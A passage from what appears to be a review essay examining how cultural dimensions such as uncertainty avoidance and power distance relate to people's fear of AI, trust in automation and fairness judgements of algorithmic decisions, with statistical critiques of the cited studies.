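If a researcher then measured a gap of about 0.7 in Japan, uncertainty avoidance would look like a poor explanation, while the other two would remain hard to tell apart. Recruiting 10,000 more Americans and Chinese would have made the estimates of 1.0 and 0.5 more precise, but with still only two data points, it wouldn't have helped separate the explanations.

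Differences between countries may also have explanations other than Hofstede's dimensions. Yam and colleagues cite history and exposure, as well as religion, to explain why Asian and Western reactions to machines differ. China, Japan and South Korea were among the four largest markets for industrial robots in 2020, so people there may be more used to machines. With k countries, a researcher can separate at most k − 1 such explanations, assuming nothing else affects the gap. In practice, every country has other peculiarities that could affect it, so testing even one dimension requires many more than two countries.

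The choice of countries can also mislead researchers about which dimension they are varying. Zhang and colleagues describe East Asian cultures as strong in uncertainty avoidance. This fits Japan and South Korea, but China scores below the United States on Hofstede's index. Someone who used their results as evidence about uncertainty avoidance could get the direction wrong. Pooling countries doesn't solve this. The OECD includes both Denmark, which scores 23 on uncertainty avoidance, and Greece, which scores 112. India scores 40, so neither side is clearly higher on this dimension when Agrawal and colleagues compare India with the OECD.

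A comparison of two countries can still show that a preference isn't universal, as Agrawal and colleagues' comparison did for capacity trust. It can also count against a theory that predicts a large difference where researchers find none.

### Fears of AI in 20 countries

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, matched to each country's population by age and gender. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

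Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. The ranking of jobs was similar across countries. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

To check whether the national differences were due to chance, Dong and colleagues built 20 artificial countries, each from 500 answers drawn at random from the whole survey. Depending on the job, the variance between country averages was 1.0 to 4.2 for the artificial countries and 13.2 to 37.1 for the real ones, so chance doesn't explain the differences. But they are modest compared with the differences between individuals. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points (an assumed figure that would fit the artificial countries), nationality would account for roughly 1 to 4 per cent of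 the variation in fear, close to the low shares in the surveys of attitudes to AI.

Countries where people feared AI more weren't always less willing to use it. Indians and Saudis were among the most afraid here, but they were also among the most willing to give roles to AI in Yankouskaya and colleagues' survey. People may fear a technology and still want it, or respondents in some countries may tend to choose higher numbers whatever the question.

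### How the trait-mismatch model works

Dong and colleagues propose that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human traits the job requires. Their model has four steps.

1. Each participant rates how much a good holder of the job should have each of eight traits, from 0 to 100.
2. The participant rates how far AI, at its full potential, could have each trait.
3. For each job, the researchers count the traits on which AI's potential is at least as high as the requirement. This count, the match, runs from 0 to 8.
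4. They test whether fear falls as the match rises.

The statistical model for the last step is

fear = a − b × match + the country's deviation + the person's deviation + error,

so that people and countries may be more or less fearful in general. An invented participant shows how the count works.

| Trait | AI's potential | Required of a judge | Required of a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 30 | 40 | 30 |
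| Sincere | 45 | 85 | 60 |
| Tolerant | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Fair | 65 | 95 | 70 |
| Competent | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Determined | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| Intelligent | 90 | 85 | 75 |
| Imaginative | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| **Match** | | **2** | **4** |

AI meets two of this participant's requirements for a judge, intelligence and imagination, and four of their requirements for a journalist, so the model predicts more fear of an AI judge than of an AI journalist. The count is crude because it ignores the size of each shortfall. AI falls 30 points short of the fairness this participant wants from a judge and only 5 points short of what they want from a journalist, but both count as failures.

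Each additional match was associated with about 1 point less fear on a 100-point scale, so the difference between no matches and all eight would be only about 8 points. Dong and colleagues had registered in advance the prediction that more matches would go with less fear, and it held. But the number of matches explained just 0.4 per cent of the variation between individual answers, so it helps very little in predicting how afraid a particular person will be.

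They then averaged the answers for each job in each country, which gives 120 pairs of averages. Across these averages, the match explained 40 per cent of the variation. Averaging over 500 people removes most of the personal differences that obscure the relation among individuals, which helps explain the rise from 0.4 per cent to 40 per cent.

The 120 averages differ between jobs as well as between countries, so the 40 per cent isn't the share of national differences that the model explains. People everywhere fear AI judges more than AI journalists, for example. When Dong and colleagues allowed each job its own general level of fear, the share explained fell to about 15 per cent. Much of what the model explains seems to be why people fear AI more in some jobs than in others, which it could do even if culture had no influence.

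People's expectations of the job also mattered more than their opinion of AI. Requirements alone explained about 28 per cent of the variation between the averages, while AI's perceived potential alone explained almost none. So people in a country with a low opinion of AI may not fear it, perhaps because they ask less of their managers or care workers.

The model's expected relation between match and fear didn't appear in China, Japan or Turkey, the three least fearful countries. Dong and colleagues sensibly avoid drawing strong conclusions from this, because a few exceptions among 20 countries could be chance. It is more troubling that the model usually underestimates fear of AI judges. Of the six jobs, judging most clearly consists of making decisions about other people, so the model's eight personality traits may leave out what people dislike most about algorithmic decisions.

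Participants also didn't rate a human in the same job. They said what a good judge should be like, which may be very different from the judges they have. Someone who thinks local judges are lazy and unfair could rate AI as a poor match for a good judge, fear it, and still prefer it to a human judge. The survey therefore explains fear of AI but doesn't measure how much people prefer a human to an algorithm.

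Dong and colleagues tested cultural dimensions directly by correlating countries' fear of AI in each of six jobs with 11 national indices. These included wealth, religiosity, the rule of law and five of Hofstede's dimensions, among them power distance and individualism but not uncertainty avoidance. None of the correlations was significant for any job. This is weak evidence against a cultural effect, because with 20 countries a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Even if a dimension's true correlation with fear were 0.5, a test with 20 countries would fail to detect it roughly four times in ten.

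## Does uncertainty avoidance make people more critical of an algorithm's decision?

Researchers who study reactions to new technology have examined uncertainty avoidance more than any of Hofstede's other dimensions. There are good arguments that it could make people either more or less critical of algorithmic decisions.

### Two opposite predictions

Hofstede describes uncertainty avoidance as anxiety about the unknown, so people who dislike uncertainty might dislike algorithmic decisions because the software is unfamiliar and hard to understand. Few loan applicants, for example, could say how a bank's software weighs their salary against their debts.

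But the software also applies the same formula to every applicant, whereas a loan officer might be stricter on a bad day. A person who wants settled rules could find that consistency reassuring. GLOBE defines uncertainty avoidance in terms of reliance on norms, rules and procedures, which suggests that it could make people less critical of the algorithm's decision.

Yankouskaya and colleagues describe the same conflict in anxious people, who may treat AI as a stable and predictable authority or fear its opacity and a loss of control. *Riding on uncertainty* offers some support for the first response. In two experiments, customers thought robots were more useful than human staff when the service was highly uncertain. But the experiments varied how uncertain the situation was, and a customer's general dislike of uncertainty may have a different effect.

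To separate the predictions, researchers need to measure how the human–algorithm gap changes with uncertainty avoidance. The gap should grow if algorithms repel people who avoid uncertainty and shrink if algorithms attract them. Here are some invented ratings out of 7.

| | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Human–algorithm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty avoidance | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| High, if algorithms repel | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
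| High, if algorithms attract | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

Ratings of the algorithm alone would again be misleading, since they fall below 4.5 even if the attraction is real.

The gap could also stay at 0.5 because the two effects cancel out. A researcher could detect this by varying the description of the software. If opacity repels people, the gap should grow with uncertainty avoidance mainly when participants read that nobody can explain the decisions. If fixed rules attract people, the gap should shrink with uncertainty avoidance mainly when participants read that the software applies a published list of criteria.

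### Judging a biased loan model

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, came closest to studying the relevant kind of algorithmic decision. They obtained 1,000 real loan decisions from a financial company and trained a model on 70 per cent of them. The model was biased against foreigners, accepting them at 0.718 times the rate for citizens. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as discrimination. The ratio in the company's original data was 0.854, so the bias became worse in training.

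The researchers then recruited 388 people online and gave them 20 minutes to explore the model's decisions on the other 300 applications. Participants could compare similar applicants, see what had influenced a decision and suggest different weights. They could also mark any number of decisions as fair or unfair. On average they marked 27.8 as fair and 6.8 as unfair.

Nakao and colleagues assigned each participant the Hofstede scores of their country, a step that needs its own justification. They then divided participants into high and low groups at the average score of all countries, which was 67.64 for uncertainty avoidance. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups didn't really differ.

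| Average per participant | Low group | High group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions marked unfair | 4.54 | 7.37 | below 0.001 |
| Decisions marked fair | 23.33 | 28.99 | 0.250 |
| Unfair share of marked decisions | 0.166 | 0.219 | 0.014 |

Nakao and colleagues found that people from countries high in uncertainty avoidance were more critical, but this result could be due to chance. They made the same three comparisons for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, which gives 18 tests. If no dimension had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 per cent.

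The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests (18) to give about 0.0028. The result for the number of decisions marked unfair meets this stricter threshold, but the result for the unfair share doesn't. The correction is somewhat too strict here because the tests overlap (the share is calculated from the two counts), but the result for the share is still weak evidence.

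Nakao and colleagues also tested all the high and low groups together, which gave a p-value of 0.013 for the number marked unfair and 0.151 for the share. Neither p-value is reliable, because the test assumes that no one is in more than one group, but each participant was in six, one for each dimension.

The difference between the number and the share matters because members of the high group marked more decisions of both kinds, about 36.4 on average compared with 27.9 in the low group. If they had called the same proportion unfair as the low group did, they would have marked about 5.9 decisions unfair on average instead of 7.4. So roughly half of the difference of 2.8 between the groups comes from judging decisions more harshly. The other half comes from marking more decisions, which may just be a sign of diligence.

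The two groups were also unequal in size, with the reported statistics implying about 309 people in the high group and 79 in the low group. Of the 388 participants, 345 came from Europe. A randomly chosen person from the high group would have marked more decisions unfair than a randomly chosen person from the low group about 62 per cent of the time (counting ties as half). This difference is modest, and the p-values probably overstate the evidence for it because people from the same country tend to resemble each other.

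Only one other result passes the Bonferroni threshold, and it makes the cultural explanation less certain. People from countries high in indulgence, Hofstede's term for how freely a society lets people enjoy life, marked fewer decisions unfair (p = 0.002). Britain scores low on uncertainty avoidance and high on indulgence, while Poland is the reverse. Both results could therefore come from largely the same European countries, and the cause could be either dimension or something else about those countries.

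It's also unclear what participants meant by "unfair". In the high group, 34 per cent said they had considered whether applicants could afford the loan, compared with 23 per cent in the low group. Nakao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for objective criteria. If so, some participants may have objected to loans the model approved as well as ones it refused. People who marked a larger share of decisions unfair also didn't necessarily think the whole system was unfair, since the correlation between that share and their final rating of the system's fairness was only −0.22.

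### Worries about AI in ten European countries

People can also be critical of AI before they see any of its decisions. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, used a survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries from November 2019. It asked whether respondents were concerned that AI could lead to

- situations where there is nobody to complain to (39 per cent were),
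- situations where it is unclear who is responsible, such as an accident with a self-driving car (50 per cent),
- discrimination, for example in decisions about recruitment or creditworthiness (44 per cent).

Wilczek and colleagues report that people in countries higher in uncertainty avoidance were more likely to worry about having nobody to complain to and about unclear responsibility. Each additional point on Hofstede's index went with an increase in the log-odds of 0.015 for the first worry and 0.010 for the second. Uncertainty avoidance was not significantly related to worries about discrimination, although that question came closest to asking about algorithmic decisions.

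An effect of 0.015 per point would make the odds of worrying about having nobody to complain to nearly three times as high for a Pole as for an otherwise similar Dane, because Poland scores 70 points higher than Denmark. But the correlation between people's country score and this worry was only 0.024. The correlations Wilczek and colleagues report also imply that about 42 per cent of Danes and Swedes had this worry, compared with about 36 per cent of Czechs and Poles.

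The estimate is large because of how the model controls for the news media. Wilczek and colleagues grouped the countries by type of media system, which produced five pairs, and let each pair have its own general level of worry. The model therefore estimates the effect of uncertainty avoidance only from differences within pairs. It compares Danes with Swedes and Poles with Czechs, but not Danes with Poles.

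| Pair | Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland and the United Kingdom | 35 and 35 | 0 |
| Germany and Austria | 65 and 70 | 5 |
| Denmark and Sweden | 23 and 29 | 6 |
| Italy and France | 75 and 86 | 11 |
| Czech Republic and Poland | 74 and 93 | 19 |

In this kind of model, the influence of a pair of countries grows with the square of the difference in their scores. After adjusting for sample size, roughly two thirds of the estimate comes from comparing Poles with Czechs, and about a fifth from comparing the French with Italians. The finding mostly means that Poles were more worried than Czechs, a difference that could have many explanations besides uncertainty avoidance.

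With only ten countries, controlling for differences between five media systems leaves very little information about culture, although it was reasonable to worry that newspapers shape people's fears.

Wilczek and colleagues also asked who should make sure that AI is ethical. People with any of the three concerns were more likely to want government intervention. People in countries with high uncertainty avoidance were somewhat less likely than others to want it (a correlation of −0.14 without any controls), but the relation was not significant once the model included the media systems. They were also more willing to leave the matter to industry. The negative correlation is compatible with Hofstede's insistence that uncertainty avoidance has nothing to do with following rules, though it would be surprising if his index measured a wish for them.

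### People who like rules at work

Gupta, Parra and Dennehy (2021), in *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations*, asked 387 people in the United States about their own values instead of using country scores. Participants imagined that software treated them differently from a friend who was practically identical to them except for race or gender. In one of the seven scenarios, a bank's app offered the friend loans at higher interest rates. Participants rated how likely they were to question each outcome, from 1 to 5.

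People who scored one point higher on uncertainty avoidance, also measured out of 5, scored 0.19 points higher on how likely they were to question racial bias and 0.13 points higher on how likely they were to question gender bias. For comparison, women scored 0.26 points higher than men on how likely they were to question racial bias.

These scores mainly measure how much people like rules at work. Gupta and colleagues started with five statements and dropped two that fitted poorly with the rest. The three they kept say that rules tell workers what the organization expects, that order and structure are important at work, and that instructions should be spelled out in detail. One of the dropped statements was the closest of the five to fear of the unknown. It said that a known bad situation is better than an uncertain one that might be better. Without it, the result provides little evidence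 about whether such fear makes people critical of software.

It makes sense that people who like clear rules object when software treats equals unequally. But they might object just as much if a bank clerk had offered the friend a worse rate, and Gupta and colleagues didn't ask about human decisions. The friend is also the one who loses out in every scenario, and people might react more or less strongly if their own loan were refused.

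Some of the effect may come from how people use rating scales. Participants who agreed more strongly that men are preferable to women in high-level positions, and with similar statements, also rated themselves more likely to question gender bias, by 0.24 points for each point of agreement. Gupta and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people with such "masculine" values to care about merit. A simpler explanation is that some participants chose high numbers whatever the question, which would also have inflated the result for uncertainty avoidance.

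The reported tests also seem to treat the 2,709 answers, seven from each person, as nearly independent. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.5 (an assumed figure), the true standard errors would be about twice those reported. The racial bias result would still be significant, but the gender bias result wouldn't.

An older study, *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2016), linked a liking for rules to more trust in automation. It surveyed 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey about their values and their general trust in automation. The survey's items on uncertainty avoidance also concern instructions, rules and procedures. Students higher in uncertainty avoidance trusted automation more in the United States (a correlation of 0.30) and Turkey (0.20), but there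 was no significant relation in Taiwan.

The differences between the three countries would have suggested the opposite conclusion to anyone who used Hofstede's scores.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation (out of 5) | 3.69 | 3.53 | 3.33 |
| Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance score | 46 | 69 | 85 |
| Students' own uncertainty avoidance (out of 5) | 4.18 | 3.55 | 3.92 |

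Trust falls as a country's Hofstede score for uncertainty avoidance rises. But the American students were the highest in uncertainty avoidance by their own answers, although the United States has the lowest Hofstede score of the countries compared. Chien and colleagues point out that the students differ from the IBM employees Hofstede surveyed in age, education and experience with technology. The students also answered different questions.

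The American results on trust and on questioning bias are compatible. Someone who likes rules could trust automation in general because it is consistent, and still object strongly when it breaks the rule that equals should be treated equally. Nakao and colleagues' model was biased too, so neither their study nor Gupta and colleagues' shows how people high in uncertainty avoidance would react to software that treated everyone alike. An experiment could test this explanation by showing participants both biased and fair software. If the explanation is right, people who like rules should be more critical than others of the biased software and less critical of the fair software.

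### Relying on software

People who say they distrust software may still depend on it. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, also by Chien and colleagues, describes how the same American, Taiwanese and Turkish students behaved in a simulation with five drones. Software marked possible targets in each drone's pictures, and a coloured border showed how certain the identification was. The students could attack, declare the scene safe, or wait three seconds for a clearer picture.

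The Turkish students, whose country has the highest uncertainty avoidance score of the three, trusted the software least. But how often students accepted the targets the software had marked did not differ significantly between countries. The Turkish students asked for the clearer picture least often, in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for Americans and 51 per cent for Taiwanese. After the software's first mistake, they wrongly followed its advice 45 per cent of the time, compared with about a third in the other two countries.

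This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that uncertainty avoidance lowers trust and low trust makes people reject the machine. But the behavioural results compare countries, so they don't directly test the effect of uncertainty avoidance. The Turkish students were also less accurate overall and may have found the task harder.

Schwanz, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task*, measured each participant's uncertainty avoidance. They asked 103 people at an American university, 81 per cent of them South Asian, to decide whether a display contained more squares or more diamonds. In some blocks, an AI aid showed its answer and its confidence. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time in one block and 60 per cent in another.

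Uncertainty avoidance had no significant relation with accuracy, with or without the aid. People who scored higher on it took slightly longer to respond without an aid, by about a tenth of a second per point on the values scale, but not significantly longer with one. This is weak evidence that the AI reassured them, because Schwanz and colleagues examined 180 relations, covering five values, nine combinations of display and AI, and four outcomes. About nine of these would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance alone, and the estimates for response time were only just significant.

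The task was also a poor test of reliance. Participants answered correctly about 93 per cent of the time on their own, far more often than the aid did, so they had little reason to follow it. People may also care much less about whether an algorithm counts squares than about whether one decides on their loan.

### Explanations that come after the results

Some recent papers use uncertainty avoidance only to explain results they already have. *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026) reports that 202 computer science students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan rated their trust in AI at 3.11 out of 5 on average. It attributes their "healthy skepticism" to the high uncertainty avoidance of Arab countries. But the survey had no comparison group from a country with low uncertainty avoidance, so we can't tell whether 3.11 is unusually low. And 98 per cent of the students had used AI,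 which doesn't suggest much fear of an unfamiliar technology.

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) examines what makes people trust chatbots for emotional support. How human the chatbot seemed mattered more for trust in English-speaking countries than in southern Europe, which the paper attributes to low uncertainty avoidance in English-speaking countries. Privacy also mattered a great deal for trust in those countries. The paper calls this counterintuitive for people who tolerate uncertainty, and suggests weaker data protection law as the reason. Both explanations may be true, but the results can't count as evidence for uncertainty avoidance if it is used to explain only the results that fit and the law is used to explain the rest.

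Other research relates culture to AI more systematically but doesn't measure how people judge decisions. *The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues) found that countries with higher uncertainty avoidance tend to score lower on an index of how ready their governments are to use AI. But a government can be badly prepared for AI even if its citizens would welcome it. A study by Wang, cited in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), found that gender, age and education were strongly associated with attitudes to AI, while national culture had a secondary role. We would expect this even if culture mattered, since most variation in attitudes is between people in the same country.

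### Criticism, perceived risk and reliance

Uncertainty avoidance predicts criticism of biased software better than it predicts perceived risk, reliance or trust. People from countries that score high on it marked more loan decisions unfair, and Americans who liked workplace rules were more inclined to question bias. Both effects are modest and may partly reflect how many decisions people marked or how they used the rating scale. The evidence on perceived risk is much weaker because it depends mainly on a comparison of Poland with the Czech Republic, and uncertainty avoidance didn't predict worries about discrimination at all. There is no good evidence that it predicts reliance. Among American and Turkish students, higher uncertainty avoidance went with more trust in automation, the opposite of what a general fear of unfamiliar machines would produce.

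Participants in these studies never judged the same decision made by a human. People high in uncertainty avoidance may be more critical of biased decisions whoever makes them, and the difference between how they judge algorithms and humans could be larger or smaller than other people's, or the same.

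## Do power distance and local ideas of justice change what people accept as fair?

Most research on culture and fairness concerns decisions made by people, usually managers. Psychologists have studied how people think rewards should be divided and how they think a manager should make the decision. Power distance could affect either judgment, and so could local ideas of justice that aren't covered by any cultural dimension.

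### Merit, equality and need

People can use at least three rules to judge whether an outcome is fair. Equity rewards people in proportion to what they contribute, equality gives everyone the same amount, and need gives more to people who need more. Suppose a delivery company's software divides a 900-euro bonus between two riders. One made 200 deliveries, while the other made 100 and supports three children. Equity would give them 600 and 300 euros, equality would give them 450 each, and a rule based on need might give the parent 600. People can therefore disagree about whether the software is fair even if they know exactly how it works.

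*Justice for all?* (Morris and Leung, 1999) describes a theory that people choose the allocation rule that suits their goal. Equity encourages productivity, equality preserves harmony, and need protects welfare. Researchers expected members of collectivist societies to favour equality because they value harmony within the group, but the results were mixed. Chinese participants were sometimes more generous to members of their own group than Americans were, but Indonesians preferred equity, as Americans did. One team measured how collectivist each participant was and found that this didn't adequately explain the Chinese participants' generosity.

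In the best-known comparison of India and the United States, Berman, Murphy-Berman and Singh (1985) found that Indians followed the need rule more than Americans did. Morris and Leung mention that this may be because scarcity is more visible in India and makes people think first of the recipient's welfare. The difference also seems to depend on what is being divided. *Organizational Justice Across Cultures*, a review of 74 papers by Silva and Caetano (2016), reports a related 1984 study in which people in both countries favoured the needy over the deserving when sharing out a cut in money.

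Later studies cast doubt on a general Indian preference for need. Krishnan asked 76 female college students in India about dividing things other than money. They favoured both merit and need, depending largely on what was being divided, and scarcity made no significant difference. The sample was small, but we would expect scarcity to have some effect if it were the main reason for the earlier result.

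People in different Asian societies also disagree about what is fair. Murphy-Berman and Berman (2002), in *Cross-cultural differences in perceptions of distributive justice*, found that respondents in Hong Kong thought it fairer to allocate resources by merit, while Indonesians thought it fairer to allocate them by need. Researchers usually describe both societies as collectivist and high in power distance, so neither dimension obviously explains the difference. The Hong Kong respondents also thought that a person who allocated by merit was less nice and more selfish. Software that divides money by merit might escape this criticism, since few people would call it selfish.

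Power distance seems to affect whether people prefer equity or equality. Silva and Caetano describe a meta-analysis of 14 countries by Fischer and Smith, who found that people in more hierarchical societies preferred equity more strongly. Collectivism didn't significantly predict the preference. People in hierarchical societies may therefore be more comfortable with software that gives large rewards to a few high performers.

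But people who agree on equity can still disagree about what counts as a contribution. Silva and Caetano report that people in hierarchical, collectivist societies tend to count seniority, personal connections and social skills, while people in more individualist and egalitarian ones may count only performance. An employee who thinks ten years of loyalty should count could see the delivery software as inequitable, even though its designers chose the formula to satisfy equity. Researchers who asked only whether rewards should follow merit would miss this disagreement.

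### Having a say

Procedural fairness also has several parts, including applying the same rules to everyone, using accurate information, correcting mistakes and treating people with respect. Researchers have paid most attention to voice, the chance to give one's views before a decision. In studies done mainly in the United States, people reacted worse to decisions when they had little voice.

Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, argued that people object to having no say in decisions mainly when they think they are entitled to one. People who accept that superiors decide alone should therefore mind less. The researchers asked business students to imagine that their company was reorganising under a new manager. Some students read that the manager repeatedly consulted staff, and others read that the manager just announced decisions. The students then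 rated how committed they would feel to the company. The first experiment compared students in the United States and China, using a scale from 1 to 5. The second compared students in the United States and Mexico, using a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Not consulted | Consulted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| China | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| United States, second experiment | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
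| Mexico | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Commitment was about the same in both countries when the manager consulted people, but it fell much further in the United States when the manager didn't.

Unlike most researchers who compare two countries, Brockner and colleagues also measured the cultural dimension they thought responsible. Students said how far they agreed, for example, that people at lower levels should carry out requests from above without question. The researchers then let the effect of voice vary with both country and power distance:

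commitment = other terms + d₁·(voice × country) + d₂·(voice × power distance).

If power distance explains why the countries differ, d₁ should shrink towards zero while d₂ remains. In the comparison with Mexico, d₁ was no longer significant and d₂ still was. In the comparison with China, neither was significant. The power distance questions in that experiment had a reliability of only 0.26 within each country, so they could hardly separate a student's own values from the student's nationality.

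Another possible explanation is that the Chinese and Mexican students were less inclined to see a manager who announces decisions as shutting them out. Students also rated how far the manager tried to involve them, and the Chinese and Mexican students saw less difference between the two managers than the American students did. The ratings differed by 0.66 points in China and 2.46 in the United States. Dividing the change in commitment by this difference gives a rise of 0.50 for each point of perceived involvement in China and 0.38 in the United States. In the second experiment, the figures were 0.38 in Mexico and 0.32 in the United States. These ratios are imprecise, but they give no sign that being involved mattered less to the Chinese and Mexican students.

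Brockner and colleagues noticed this problem, so they compared students by how involved they felt, regardless of which story they had read. Feeling involved was more strongly linked to commitment in the United States than in China, and among people lower in power distance in both experiments. This supports their explanation, but the students were not randomly assigned to feel more or less involved. Someone who likes managers in general might both feel more involved and be more committed.

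Two further studies measured how much say people felt they had in real situations. Among 450 students who recalled a recent dispute, the correlation between feeling they had a say and being satisfied with the resolution was 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong. The second study was done at one pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou, so differences between countries can't explain its results. Among employees low in power distance, those who felt they had more say were more committed to the company (a correlation of 0.38) and more satisfied with their jobs (0.35). Among employees high in power distance, both correlations were close to zero.

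Across the four studies, letting the effect of voice vary with country or power distance explained about 1 to 4 per cent more of the variation in people's answers, a modest effect. In the second experiment, being ignored lowered commitment by 1.49 points among students low in power distance and by 1.06 among those high in it, so being ignored can still matter a good deal to people who accept hierarchy.

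### Reactions to unfairness and judgements of it

Commitment and job satisfaction don't measure perceived fairness, since an employee may think a decision unfair but stay loyal because she expects nothing better. Brockner and colleagues mention two earlier studies by Lind, Tyler and Huo in which the link between having a say and perceived fairness was about equally strong in cultures with low and high power distance. People in both kinds of culture might therefore agree that being heard is fairer but differ in how much they resent not being heard.

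In *Voice or Consistency?*, Summereder, Streicher and Batinic (2014) found that power distance can change the fairness judgement itself. They asked 161 Austrian employees to rate two supervisors from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). One decided on cost cuts without letting employees make suggestions. The other graded employees' presentations with no recognisable pattern. Employees higher in power distance rated the first supervisor as less unfair (a correlation of 0.30), but power distance was not significantly correlated with ratings of the second (0.09).

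The comparison with the inconsistent supervisor counts against the idea that people high in power distance excuse whatever a boss does. But the stories differed in topic as well as in voice and consistency. One was about cuts and the other about public grading, and people who accept hierarchy might feel differently about those too.

An earlier experiment by Summereder and colleagues used closer comparisons. They divided 258 students from ten countries into two groups by Hofstede's scores and asked how much they would trust a manager who had reallocated the offices. Being consulted mattered much more in the group from Austria, Germany and Australia than in the group from seven Asian countries. Whether the manager followed clear rules mattered in both groups, and the difference wasn't significant. The researchers had expected people high in power distance to care more about consistency, but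 neither experiment supported this.

Meta-analyses of workplace research also suggest that unfairness does more damage where power distance is low. *Employee Justice Across Cultures* (Shao, Rupp and colleagues, 2013) combined 495 samples, totalling over 190,000 employees, from 32 countries and regions. Perceived justice was most strongly linked to employees' attitudes and behaviour towards their supervisors and employers in nations that were individualist, feminine in Hofstede's sense, high in uncertainty avoidance and low in power distance. *Abusive supervision and employee deviance* (Park, Hoobler and Wu) combined 79 samples and found that abusive bosses had stronger negative effects in cultures with lower power distance.

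These results concern the effects of judging something unfair, and don't show that people in hierarchical societies judge fewer things unfair. They also rely on differences between countries, which may have other causes. Only 19 per cent of the empirical studies Silva and Caetano reviewed measured cultural variables, and many of the rest used nationality as a stand-in for culture.

### What this predicts for algorithms

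Research on voice suggests that the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions should be smaller where power distance is high. A loan applicant can explain to a loan officer why she missed two payments, but she can't usually argue with the bank's software. If people high in power distance care less about arguing their case, they should lose less when software replaces the officer. The software's consistency should appeal to everyone about equally.

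But people who accept hierarchy may accept a decision because of who made it. A bank manager or senior official has a rank that software lacks, and someone who willingly defers to a superior might find it insulting to be judged by a machine. This would widen the gap between how people judge human and algorithmic decisions where power distance is high.

Suppose that the human listens but is inconsistent, while the software is consistent but doesn't listen. In a simple model,

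gap = value of being heard − value of consistency + value of the human's standing.

These invented values, in points on a fairness scale, show how the prediction can reverse.

| | Being heard | Consistency | Human's standing | Human–algorithm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low power distance | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| High, if only the value of being heard differs | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| High, if standing also matters more | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

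In the second row, people high in power distance slightly prefer the software. In the third row, they prefer the human even more than people low in power distance do. Opposite effects could also cancel out and leave the gap unchanged, as with uncertainty avoidance.

The model's assumptions won't always hold. Many loan officers never meet the applicant, so replacing those officers with software takes away no voice. A bank could also let applicants explain unusual circumstances to its software before it decides. And if a ministry announces that its system will decide who gets a benefit, people who defer to the ministry may defer to the system too. An experiment would therefore have to vary who decides separately from whether applicants can argue their case.

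Expectations also affect what people accept as fair. Summereder and colleagues describe an experiment by Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke in which being allowed to speak made a procedure seem fairer only to people who had expected to be allowed to. In a country where banks have never listened to applicants, people may not miss the chance to speak when software starts making the decisions. This would look like an effect of power distance even if it came entirely from experience with banks.

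Asking people directly how much they want a bank to listen to them might work better, because Morris and Leung report that specific beliefs predict judgements of justice better than very general values do. For example, a person can believe employees should obey their managers and still expect a bank to listen to its customers.

### The direct evidence is thin

Hardly any studies have both measured people's power distance and asked them how fair the same decision is when a human or an algorithm makes it. The closest studies differ from this design in important ways.

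Fan and Liu (2022), in *Exploring the role of AI algorithmic agents*, compared how consumers respond to algorithms that only carry out instructions, algorithms that assist the consumer and algorithms that decide independently. In three studies, consumers responded best to the algorithms that assist. Fan and Liu also report that consumers' power distance changed how the algorithm's autonomy affected their confidence in their own abilities and their purchase decisions.

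They had predicted that consumers high in power distance would react worse to very autonomous algorithms. They reasoned that such people have a stronger sense of status and prefer to decide for themselves, while people low in power distance are more cooperative and forgiving. Their example is senior executives who resist letting AI make high-level decisions.

The argument is about people at the top of a hierarchy, whereas power distance is usually defined by how far those lower down accept their position. An algorithm that chooses a shopper's shoes takes over a decision that belonged to the shopper, but a bank decides on a loan with or without an algorithm. Someone who accepts hierarchy could therefore resent an algorithm choosing their shoes and still accept one deciding on their loan. Purchase decisions also aren't judgements of fairness, since people may buy what an algorithm suggests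 because it's convenient.

Silva and Caetano describe a study in which Lunnan and Traavik asked managers in China, Lithuania and Norway how fair they found standardised tools for assessing employees. The study doesn't concern algorithms, but it comes closer to the question of rules. Managers higher in power distance viewed the tools more favourably, and managers in China and Lithuania considered them fairer than managers in Norway did. This fits the prediction that people who accept hierarchy mind impersonal assessment less. But managers are more likely than ordinary employees to be the ones using the tools.

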